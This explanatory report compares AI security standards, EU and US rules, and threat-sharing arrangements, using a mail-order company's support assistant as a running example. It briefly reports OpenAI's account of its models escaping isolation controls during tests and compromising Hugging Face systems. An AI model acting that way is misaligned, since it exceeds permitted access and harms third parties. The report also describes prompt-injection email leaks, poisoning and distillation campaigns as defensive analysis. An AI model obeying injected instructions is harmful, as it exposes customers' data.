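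Counts of threat reports can also mislead because they depend partly on what people choose to write about. For the second quarter of 2026, HITRUST (2026) analysed 4,926 articles and 435,141 indicators of ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques. The most common technique was the ATLAS entry on phishing, which HITRUST describes as criminals using AI to deceive people. This threatens the mail-order company's staff rather than its assistant. The number of indicators rose 9% from the previous quarter, while the number of real breaches in the analysis fell from 259 to 144. At least one of these figures must depend heavily on what people chose to write about, so the officer can't use either to measure how often attackers succeed.

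### Ranges, scenarios and severity classes

If a single estimate would be too precise, the officer can use a range. Suppose the frequency could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 incidents a year, and the loss per incident from $200,000 to $1 million. The checks would then save between $14,000 and $560,000 a year. Because their $120,000 cost falls within that range, the decision depends on evidence the company does not have. To use the break-even point, the officer only needs to judge whether such an attack is likely to succeed more than once in three years. If the whole range had been above or below the cost, the company could have decided without further research.

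A scenario describes one incident in detail. For example, an attacker might send the assistant 400 emails over a weekend and collect the details of 3,000 customers before anyone comes in on Monday. The company can estimate its loss more accurately by adding up the costs of lawyers, letters to customers and lost orders. It may also notice a missing control, such as an alarm when the assistant sends an unusual number of replies. But a scenario does not show how often such an attack will happen, and a vivid one can make a rare event seem likely.

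Severity classes are the quickest method. The officer rates each threat as low, medium or high for likelihood and for harm, and deals with the worst combinations first. This is enough to sort a register with dozens of entries, but it hides large differences. If "medium" likelihood means 0.1 to 1 incidents a year and "medium" harm means $100,000 to $1 million, two threats with the same rating could have expected losses of $10,000 and $1 million. The threat's rating also wouldn't have changed after the report that led the company to reverse its decision, because 0.2 and 0.6 are in the same class.

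The methods work best together. Classes can show which entries deserve a closer look, a scenario can provide an estimate of the loss, and a range with a break-even point can inform any expensive purchase. HITRUST's threat modelling requirement does not prescribe a method or require companies to give a frequency, so an assessor can confirm that a company weighed its countermeasures but has no standard for judging whether its estimates were reasonable.

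### What the certificate proves

HITRUST presents its breach figures as evidence that certification works. In 2025, 99.62% of the environments it had certified did not report a breach. HITRUST compares this with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered one.

These numbers measure different things. HITRUST counts breaches inside the certified environment, which may be one product or data centre, while the surveys cover whole companies. One survey, by the British government, counts attacks as well as breaches in its figure of 43%. HITRUST also states that 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach over four years. But 0.56% is the average of the four yearly rates, so it is probably a yearly figure, and the four-year total would be higher.

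Some breaches may also be missing. Certified organisations must tell HITRUST about any breach they find, assessors ask about breaches one year into an r2 certificate, and HITRUST searches public sources. None of this helps if the organisation never noticed the breach. For example, an assistant could leak addresses in ordinary-looking replies for a long time without anyone noticing.

A larger problem is that certified organisations would probably have had fewer breaches than average anyway. An organisation that pays for an assessment probably has a security team, a budget and customers who demand good protection, and those that do badly get no certificate. HITRUST could test this explanation by comparing organisations that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. It already has the scores, but it would have to ask the organisations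 that failed about their breaches.

HITRUST also reports that none of the 50 largest US healthcare breaches of 2025 happened in an environment it had certified. This would suggest that certification helps if HITRUST certified a large share of the industry's systems. If it certified only one in a hundred, the most likely number would be zero even if certification had no effect. The report states that 24.5% of HITRUST's certificates are in healthcare, but not what share of healthcare systems are certified, which is the figure needed to interpret the result.

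The mail-order company could not safely use any of these numbers in its own calculation. The checks on replies would be worth buying if it took the survey's 43% as its yearly frequency, but they would save about $1,300 a year if it used the 0.38% of certified environments that reported a breach. Neither figure is specific to AI assistants.

HITRUST's claim about its AI requirements is narrower. In both quarterly analyses of 2026, it found that they covered over 97% of adversarial techniques. A technique counts as covered if HITRUST has matched it to at least one requirement that should help against it. This does not mean that the requirements would stop 97% of attacks. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* acknowledges that a control can work as designed and still become inadequate as threats change.

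The certificate is better evidence of how a company works than of how secure its assistant is. It means an outside assessor examined the company's threat management along with its other controls, and the scores were good enough on average. Known weaknesses may remain, since 65% of r2 assessments in 2025 ended with at least one corrective action plan. A business that relies on a certified provider should ask which systems the certificate covers, which version of the CSF the assessor used, which corrective plans are still open, and when the provider last added a threat to its register.

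## Germany's AIC4 catalogue and the EU AI Act: duties to keep threat knowledge current

HITRUST requires providers to look for new threats at least every six months. European standards and laws also require providers to keep their knowledge of threats current, but most do not specify how often to update it or which sources to use. The EU AI Act also names particular attacks.

### Outside contacts in ISO/IEC 27001 and C5

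ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has an annex of 93 controls. Control 5.5 requires a company to keep in contact with relevant authorities, and 5.6 with specialist groups, such as security forums and professional associations. Control 5.7, new in the 2022 edition, requires the company to produce threat intelligence by collecting and analysing information about threats. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

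The companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, describes three levels of threat intelligence. The strategic level covers broad changes, such as fraudsters beginning to target shops' support assistants. The tactical level covers attackers' methods, such as hiding instructions in an email. The operational level covers the details of particular attacks, such as the addresses that sent a wave of these emails. These controls do not mention AI, but a certified company that depends on a language model would find it hard to justify ignoring attacks on that model.

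Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a similar requirement in C5, its catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. Criterion OIS-05 of the 2020 edition requires providers to stay in contact with authorities and ministries so that they learn of current vulnerabilities and threats. Providers must use what they learn in their procedures for handling risks and vulnerabilities. The BSI includes OWASP among its examples of useful contacts. A provider with public-sector customers in Germany can meet an additional criterion by keeping in touch with the national IT situation centre and the federal computer emergency team.

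Two further criteria cover how a provider handles a warning. Under OIS-06, each risk needs an owner, who approves the measures against it and accepts the risk that remains. Under OIS-07, the provider must repeat the whole procedure when events require it, and at least once a year.

The BSI also suggests evidence that a provider could show an auditor for OIS-05: a list of the bodies it has contacted, replies from them, or records of how it passed on and dealt with the risks it learned about. The list is weak evidence, because a provider can subscribe to a newsletter without reading it. The records are much stronger. For example, an auditor could ask when the provider read Microsoft's EchoLeak advisory of 11 June 2025, which would show how current its knowledge was, and who assessed the advisory and what that person decided.

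On 7 April 2026, the BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, which incorporates requirements from a planned EU certification scheme for cloud services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. The main changes described in heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* concern conventional security, such as encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The new edition becomes binding for audits of periods from 1 June 2027, but KPMG notes that providers may use it earlier. Until then, a customer may receive a report based on either edition.

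### What AIC4 adds

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, dated 2 February 2021, extends C5 to cloud services that use machine learning. Its use is voluntary. It covers security, robustness, data quality, reliability and explainability, as well as bias where it affects security.

According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a page of questions and answers, C5 requires a provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4's criterion SR-02 requires it to include attacks specific to AI. The security and robustness criteria follow much the same cycle as the mail-order company's register. The provider keeps watching for new threats and countermeasures, assesses how exposed its service is, puts countermeasures in place and deals with the remaining risk. Cognigy's *Explainable AI*, a guide from a German chatbot company whose software has been through an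 audit, sums this up as regular tests for attacks and proactive countermeasures.

The BSI wrote AIC4 with image classifiers and conventional language processing in mind, 19 months before prompt injection got its name. But because SR-02 refers to AI-specific attacks in general, an auditor can ask a chatbot provider what it has done about prompt injection. However, an auditor who has never heard of an attack will not ask about it, and the general wording will not alert them to it.

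An AIC4 audit can take the same forms as a C5 audit. In a type 1 audit, the auditor examines whether the provider has designed suitable controls. In a type 2 audit, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. A type 2 audit suits a duty to stay informed much better, because a provider could write a good procedure for monitoring threats shortly before a type 1 audit without having followed it.

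The BSI concedes that nobody yet knows how far robustness can be audited, so it asks for transparency instead. Customers should be able to learn from the audit report what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and where its limits are. The customer then decides whether that is enough and bears any remaining risk. The mail-order company could ask its language model supplier for AIC4 and C5 reports every year, as the BSI recommends. If the AIC4 report covered only attacks on training data, the company would know that it had to investigate prompt injection itself.

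*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) suggests how to make such reports more informative. It recommends that auditors start with a defined claim about the system rather than with whatever test is available. For the mail-order company, the claim might be that no email can make the assistant reveal another customer's address. The auditor would then decide which attacks to consider, what access the attacker has, and what result would count as failure. The paper also recommends that tools link each claim to the system version, the test settings, the findings and the status of any repairs. Readers could then tell whether a reassuring result still applied after the company gave the assistant access to old emails.

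### Who has been audited

Deutsche Telekom announced that the accounting firm PwC had audited its Conversational AI Suite, a service for building customer chatbots with Cognigy's software, and confirmed that it met the AIC4 criteria. In *Trustworthy AI for your customer dialogs*, a post on Telekom's website, Riepl calls the company one of the first to go through the process. The post is evidence that a provider can pass the audit, but it does not describe which attacks PwC considered or what the provider had to know about them.

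Nobody publishes a reliable count of audited services. Providers and auditors do not report AIC4 audits to the BSI. The BSI also does not choose the auditors or read their reports, so it cannot learn which threats providers have overlooked or notice that some auditors are too lenient.

Companies that sell or advertise audits sometimes make them sound more official than they are. T Cloud Public, the cloud platform that hosts Telekom's service, says a "BSI report" confirms its security, although the BSI does not evaluate reports. KPMG offers help in obtaining "AIC4 certification", but the BSI states that no certification procedure exists. Both companies also describe C5 compliance as a precondition for an AIC4 audit, although the BSI allows, in principle, a comparable catalogue in place of C5. A customer should therefore ask for the report itself and check who wrote it, which period it covers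 and which catalogue the audit used.

The BSI's pages are inconsistent about whether a revision is under way. On one page, the BSI describes the criteria as regularly revised, and on its question-and-answer page it says a revision will cover further learning methods. But on that same question-and-answer page, it says it has decided not to update the current version because international work on test criteria and methods is still moving quickly. The explicit decision not to update is the better guide, especially since the 2021 version is still current.

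The BSI has also published separate AI catalogues for finance and public administration. According to *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, an article by the security consultancy usd, the finance catalogue turns the AI Act's abstract requirements into tests for banks and includes regular audits.

### The attacks named in the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sets stricter rules for uses of AI with greater potential for harm. Article 15(5) applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

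- data poisoning
- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

The last item is a weakness, not an attack, and the Act does not define it further. Model inversion clearly belongs under confidentiality attacks, and model extraction probably does too. The list omits prompt injection, although the term was more than a year old when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. This omission does not exempt providers, because an injected instruction is arguably an input designed to make a model err, and the general duty covers any attempt by an outsider to alter the system's outputs.

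It is also unclear whom that general duty covers. A customer who types an instruction into a chatbot is authorised to use it, so a lawyer could argue that the customer is not an "unauthorised third party". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

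The mail-order company's support assistant is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 does not apply to it. The article would apply to a system that sorted the company's job applications. The supplier of the assistant's language model may face different duties.

### General-purpose models and the dates

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them against attacks and document the tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not list attacks.

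Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety and security chapter set a "security goal" that names the kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, including non-state outsiders and insiders. They choose protections to match and reassess their whole safety framework at least once a year. The chapter's security measures focus on preventing theft of a model's parameters. Someone who distills a model by collecting its answers through thousands of accounts never accesses the parameters, so a provider could meet much of the code's security chapter without noticing such a campaign.

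The 2026 amendments to the Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. KPMG's guide to AIC4 still describes the whole Act as applicable by 2 August 2026, which was the earlier plan.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
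| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

By the time Article 15 first applies, prompt injection will have had a name for more than five years.

### A fixed list or the state of the art

A list in a law is useful because everyone can check it. An auditor can ask for the provider's measures against data poisoning, and a provider without any has no excuse. But only the EU's legislators can change Article 15, while MITRE updates ATLAS every month.

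Lawmakers can avoid this problem by referring to the state of the art, so that the duty expands as knowledge advances. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that a law referring to generally accepted technical rules is easy to apply but always lags behind technical development. A law that refers to the state of the art keeps up, but authorities and courts then have to settle disagreements among engineers.

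The AI Act and the code of practice use "state of the art" differently. Under Article 8, providers of high-risk systems must take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which suggests methods that most experts already accept. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. For example, CaMeL, the research system that separates trusted requests from untrusted text, was at the forefront when it came out in 2025, but few providers would have called it generally acknowledged.

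Either definition is hard to audit for AI systems, because a defence can do very well in its developers' own tests and still fail against a skilled attacker, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that no generally accepted criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems were detailed enough to use. It proposes criteria that can change with the technology, and that auditors fix their questions, measurements and thresholds before they see any results. This stops a provider from choosing a flattering test afterwards, but somebody still has to decide which attacks to include. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (June 2026) left much of that decision to auditors, who are to apply professional judgement and current best practice because the technology changes so fast. Two competent auditors could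 therefore reach different verdicts on the same provider.

An auditor can more easily check whether a provider keeps up with new attacks than whether it has reached the state of the art. The law could require a provider to name its sources, read them at a fixed interval, and record a decision on each relevant attack. An auditor could check all of this without settling any dispute among researchers. But a provider could keep complete records of bad decisions, so the auditor would still need to test a few of the controls.

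### How technical standards try to bridge the two

Standards bodies can revise a technical standard without changing the law. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223, 2025), a 16-page standard from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British government code of practice and covers a system from design to disposal.

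ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. They should regularly review their threat models, which should cover AI-specific attacks "such as" data poisoning and model inversion. An auditor can start with these examples, but the words "such as" mean that a provider cannot limit its threat model to them.

The standard also requires a new review of the risks whenever somebody adds or changes a setting or configuration option. The mail-order company's decision to let its assistant search old emails would therefore have triggered a review, which HITRUST's rules would not have required.

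But ETSI sets no fixed interval for regular reviews, and following its standard does not by itself let a provider presume that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The draft standard meant for Article 15 is *prEN 18282*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Its scope repeats the Act's list, from data poisoning to model flaws, which makes it easy to match to the law. Its detailed requirements will have to cover everything the list leaves out. The legal presumption of conformity attaches to a particular edition of a harmonised standard, so a provider could follow an outdated edition and still benefit from the presumption until the Commission cites a replacement.

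### Reporting incidents and receiving warnings

European rules are much more precise about what companies must tell authorities than about what authorities must tell companies.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | What the authority must send back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No threat information |
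| Code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | 5 days for a serious security breach | No threat information |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours | No threat information |
| NIS2 Directive | Important organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers | 24 hours | First feedback, within 24 hours if possible, and advice on request |

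If an injected email made the mail-order company's assistant leak fifty addresses, the company would probably have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. Its report would describe the data, the people affected and the likely consequences. Neither the company nor the authority would have to warn other shops about the wording of the email or the weakness it exploited.

The duties also begin only after serious harm, so authorities that receive no other reports will miss many useful warnings from earlier failed attempts and near misses. EchoLeak had no known victims, so it would not have counted as a serious incident under the AI Act, although every company with a similar assistant had reason to learn about it.

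The duties to receive information, by contrast, rarely set a deadline or require anyone to supply the information. ISO/IEC 27001 and C5 require companies to seek out warnings but do not require anyone to issue them. Signatories of the code of practice draw on research papers and incident databases, which contain only what somebody has chosen to publish.

ETSI comes closest to requiring warnings between companies. If a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the operators of systems that use its model, so they can assess their exposure. The operators must then inform their users. For the mail-order company, this could be more useful than a report to an authority, because the supplier knows the model and can warn every affected customer at once. But the warning depends on the supplier following the standard, so the company should put the same duty into its contract with the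 supplier.

Such a warning still reaches only one supplier's customers. NIS2 directs EU countries to let companies share threat information with each other voluntarily, and the United States relies even more on voluntary sharing.

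## Sharing AI threat information in the United States

No general federal law requires an American AI supplier that discovers an attack to warn other suppliers. The supplier can voluntarily share what it knows with the government, with companies in its sector, or directly with rival laboratories. Since January 2025 the US government has published instructions for such reports and promised a new centre for exchanging them. It has also set up a clearinghouse and a task force whose work partly overlaps with these efforts.

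### Why suppliers share, and why they hesitate

Attackers move between suppliers, and the distillers in the September 2026 advisory allegedly automated switching between routes. If a supplier bans an attacker's account and tells nobody, the attacker may just move to a competitor.

Sharing also makes early detection more likely. Suppose five suppliers face the same campaign, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it in any month, independently of the others. A supplier on its own would take five months on average to notice it. If all five warn each other, the chance that at least one notices in the first month is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But mistakes spread in the same way. If each supplier has a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting a particular honest customer, the chance that at least one of the five will is almost 5%.

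The victim of an attack sometimes needs evidence that only another company has. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models got past isolation controls during internal security tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but only OpenAI had the full records of what its models had done.

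Suppliers still have several reasons not to share threat information. A customer whose data leaked could use a supplier's warning in court as evidence that the supplier knew about the weakness. Competitors who discuss which customers to refuse may break antitrust law. News of a successful attack can damage a supplier's reputation. The evidence of an attack often includes customers' prompts, which may contain personal data. A collection of prompts that defeat a model also shows rivals where the model is weak. The supplier takes on all these risks, while most of the benefit of sharing goes to others.

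The payment details and internet addresses behind a network of fraudulent accounts stay useful to defenders for longer than the text of a prompt injection, which attackers can easily change. But they can also be harder to share, because they may identify real people, some of them innocent.

### What CISA asks companies to report

CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. It wrote this for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, after two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies practised responding to attacks on AI. Reporting under the playbook is voluntary.

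The playbook covers incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system without lawful authority, and vulnerabilities that could lead to one. It would cover an email that makes the mail-order company's assistant leak addresses, but not a refund that the assistant promises by mistake, because nobody attacked the system.

A report should describe what happened, how and when the organisation detected it, which AI systems it affected, and how the organisation has responded. CISA also wants technical evidence. The mail-order company could send the text of the malicious email, the address in the image link that carried the data out, and the name and version of the language model. It should first remove the fifty customers' addresses, since nobody needs them to recognise the attack. Companies can also report suspicious activity before any harm occurs, which the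 European duties to report serious incidents do not cover.

The sender can limit who sees a report by giving it a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide. Red restricts the report to the people who receive it, amber and green allow progressively wider circulation, and clear allows publication. The protocol depends on trust and has no legal force. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for legal protection.

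CISA checks a report, compares it with other information, and decides how urgent it is. It can then warn other organisations, pass the information to partner agencies and foreign governments, publish an advisory, or coordinate a joint response. It can also work with a manufacturer to fix a flaw in a product before the flaw becomes public. A company that reports an attack is not guaranteed to hear about similar ones.

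Two weaknesses limit how much a supplier can expect from this. The partnership had more than 300 member organisations, but experts told Information Security Media Group that its mission was unclear and that it lacked a platform for working together. CISA has also lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and cut back its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay (2026) in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has said that the agency is ruthlessly prioritising its work, so a report about a mail-order company's assistant is unlikely to rank high.

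### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

The 2015 Act has the same abbreviation as the agency, and news reports often call it "CISA 2015". The Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to identify or describe a threat, such as a method of exploiting a vulnerability. A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks a threat, such as a filter rule.

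The act protects a company that follows its rules. Nobody can sue the company for sharing the information, and the exchange does not violate antitrust law. The public cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests, and regulators generally cannot use it to penalise the company. In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits when it reports to the government, it must normally use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department.

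Congress wrote these rules for conventional attacks, but they suit prompt injection fairly well. The text of a malicious email describes a method of exploiting a weakness, so it should qualify as an indicator. Distillation is harder to classify because the act excludes any action that "solely" violates consumer terms of service. A distiller who uses false identities to get around a ban has arguably done more than that, but a customer who openly trains a small model on the answers may have violated only the terms of service.

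The act also does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise boycotts. Suppliers therefore face less legal risk when they share the technical fingerprints of a reseller's network than when they circulate the names of suspected customers and agree to refuse them service.

The biggest practical problem is that the act keeps expiring. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and short extensions have kept it in force since then.

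| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act lapsed until Congress revived it in November |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapsed again briefly before another extension |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended it four weeks early, on 2 September |
| 11 December 2026 | Current expiry date |

A House bill of 8 December 2026 would fund the government through 19 March and extend the act again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul has long accused CISA of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful posts. Matishak expects Senator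 Maggie Hassan to take over the committee in 2027, when the Democrats gain control, which could end the stalemate.

In November 2026 a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They want a ten-year renewal through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups warn that sharing will suffer without the protections, but this is a forecast by companies that benefit from them. A count of reports before and during the two lapses would be better evidence. Their concern is still reasonable. Although sharing remains legal during a lapse, a cautious lawyer may advise against it, and a supplier cannot easily commit to a permanent exchange when the protections may expire within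 months.

### ANCHOR-CI and the missing protection

Companies also want to discuss problems beyond indicators and defensive measures, such as which systems would fail first in a large attack. From 2006 they could do this with officials through a council called CIPAC, which DHS abolished in 2025.

Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), began about 15 months later. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, reported the launch on 2 July 2026. The new framework can set up working groups on specific topics and include operators that had no clear place in the old one, so it could in principle cover attacks on AI.

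However, DHS left out the liability protections that had encouraged executives to talk openly about incidents in CIPAC's meetings, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. The 2015 Act provides only some of the missing protection. It would protect a hospital that shares the text of an injected email, but might not protect one that explains in a meeting why its staff took three weeks to notice the leak.

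### The AI-ISAC: a centre still on paper

Banks, hospitals, water companies and organisations in many other sectors exchange threat information through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Members report what they have seen, analysts compare the reports, and the centre sends warnings to all members.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". The plan made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for the center, together with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

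Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, gave an update at an industry event on 3 February 2026, more than six months later. A draft memo with "a couple of different options" was going through the government, and there was no timeline. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes Andersen calling the work an "ongoing policy dialogue". Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and the government wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need to build a parallel one later.

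There is still no public sign that the AI-ISAC has opened. The administration has since created other bodies for AI and cybersecurity, which may now do some of what the AI-ISAC was meant to do.

Some specialists doubt that the centre is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, that AI is one of many tools attackers use. There is no ISAC for phishing or malware, because a centre is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and help them set priorities. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and the centres exchange information through a national council. The government can already use established channels to pass on any intelligence it has about AI threats.

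IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention. But the Action Plan gives IT-ISAC's argument some support, because it separately recommends that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with companies through existing mechanisms.

The argument is stronger for attacks carried out with AI than for attacks on AI systems. A bank that receives a convincing fake voice message needs advice on fraud, and its sector's centre understands banks. But a hospital and a retailer may rent the same language model, and a prompt injection that works on one's assistant may work on the other's. If each reports only to its own sector's centre, analysts may take longer to notice the connection, and the supplier, which is best placed to change the model, may belong to neither centre.

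Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that "phishing is still phishing" may prove true even when criminals use AI, or that these threats may be fundamentally different and require new ways of sharing information (*White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Attacks on the models themselves already differ considerably from other cyberattacks, because the evidence consists of prompts, model versions and training data that a conventional centre may not know how to test.

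The national council of ISACs could also provide that expertise by setting up a joint AI team and inviting the model suppliers to join. This would probably be faster than creating a new centre, and the mail-order company could report through the retail sector's existing ISAC. The team's usefulness would depend heavily on whether the large suppliers took part, since they have the best view of attacks on their models but already have their own group.

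Another proposal would make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to federal services, tools and resources. An AI-ISAC would then look much like any other sector's centre. But the designation would fit the companies that build models and data centres better than the thousands of businesses that use them.

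### The laboratories' own exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs the exchange that concentrates most directly on attacks on AI models. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they can share three kinds of information:

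- vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of the attackers
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

The third category is about what a model can do, so it is not threat intelligence about attacks on AI. The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. It is meant for managing serious risks to national security and public safety, and only members can take part.

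Companies shared some information even before the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports. The Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 stated that, since the agreement, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance on dangerous prompts with legitimate uses, such as questions about viruses. The Forum did not publish how many reports members had sent, who sent them, or what they contained.

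In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that violated their terms. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, describes this as a plan the companies had announced and adds that they would report publicly on Chinese distillation attempts.

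Distillation fits awkwardly into the agreement. Fraudulent accounts are a form of unauthorised access, so they count as "threats", and the companies regard copied models as a security risk. But the companies also lose customers to distillation, and an exchange meant for public safety could become a way for three large competitors to protect their market. The Forum says its procedures ensure compliance with antitrust law. Outsiders could judge this better if the Forum published its rules on what members may tell each other about a customer.

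The exchange leaves out most organisations that use AI. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that develop advanced models. The mail-order company would still not receive warnings directly, though it could benefit if its supplier is a member and uses a warning to improve the model. A smaller supplier of open models may get neither the warnings nor the improvements.

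Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose whether to share information with governments. The Forum distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority within a fixed period after an incident. Voluntary sharing can happen earlier and go in both directions, so it suits unfinished findings and near misses. However, it also lets a company withhold its most embarrassing failures.

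### Gold Eagle and the White House task force

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity under the Treasury. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, its tasks are to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and prioritise repairs. The White House presented it in July under the name Gold Eagle. CISA, the Department of Defense, infrastructure operators and open-source developers contribute to it.

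Gold Eagle mainly handles flaws in ordinary software found with the help of AI. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find such flaws much faster than people can, so developers may receive reports of more flaws than they can repair. A shared clearinghouse can remove duplicate reports and direct effort to the most dangerous flaws. Officials said Gold Eagle was already collecting reports through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon University.

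This helps an AI supplier with the software around its model. Gold Eagle could handle a problem like OpenClaw's one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253, because the developers could repair it. HiddenLayer's attack on the same product is a poor match because it used prompt injection, which no patch fully removes. Suppliers may therefore not receive warnings about prompt injection, poisoning or distillation, even though the clearinghouse's description mentions "AI cyber threats".

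In early October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), the task force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. At its first meeting, it set up three subcommittees, including one for incident reporting and response.

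The task force met again on 12 November, a month before the protections in the 2015 Act were due to expire. Members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, EconoTimes reports, citing Reuters. They also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force adopted no rule and created no new protection.

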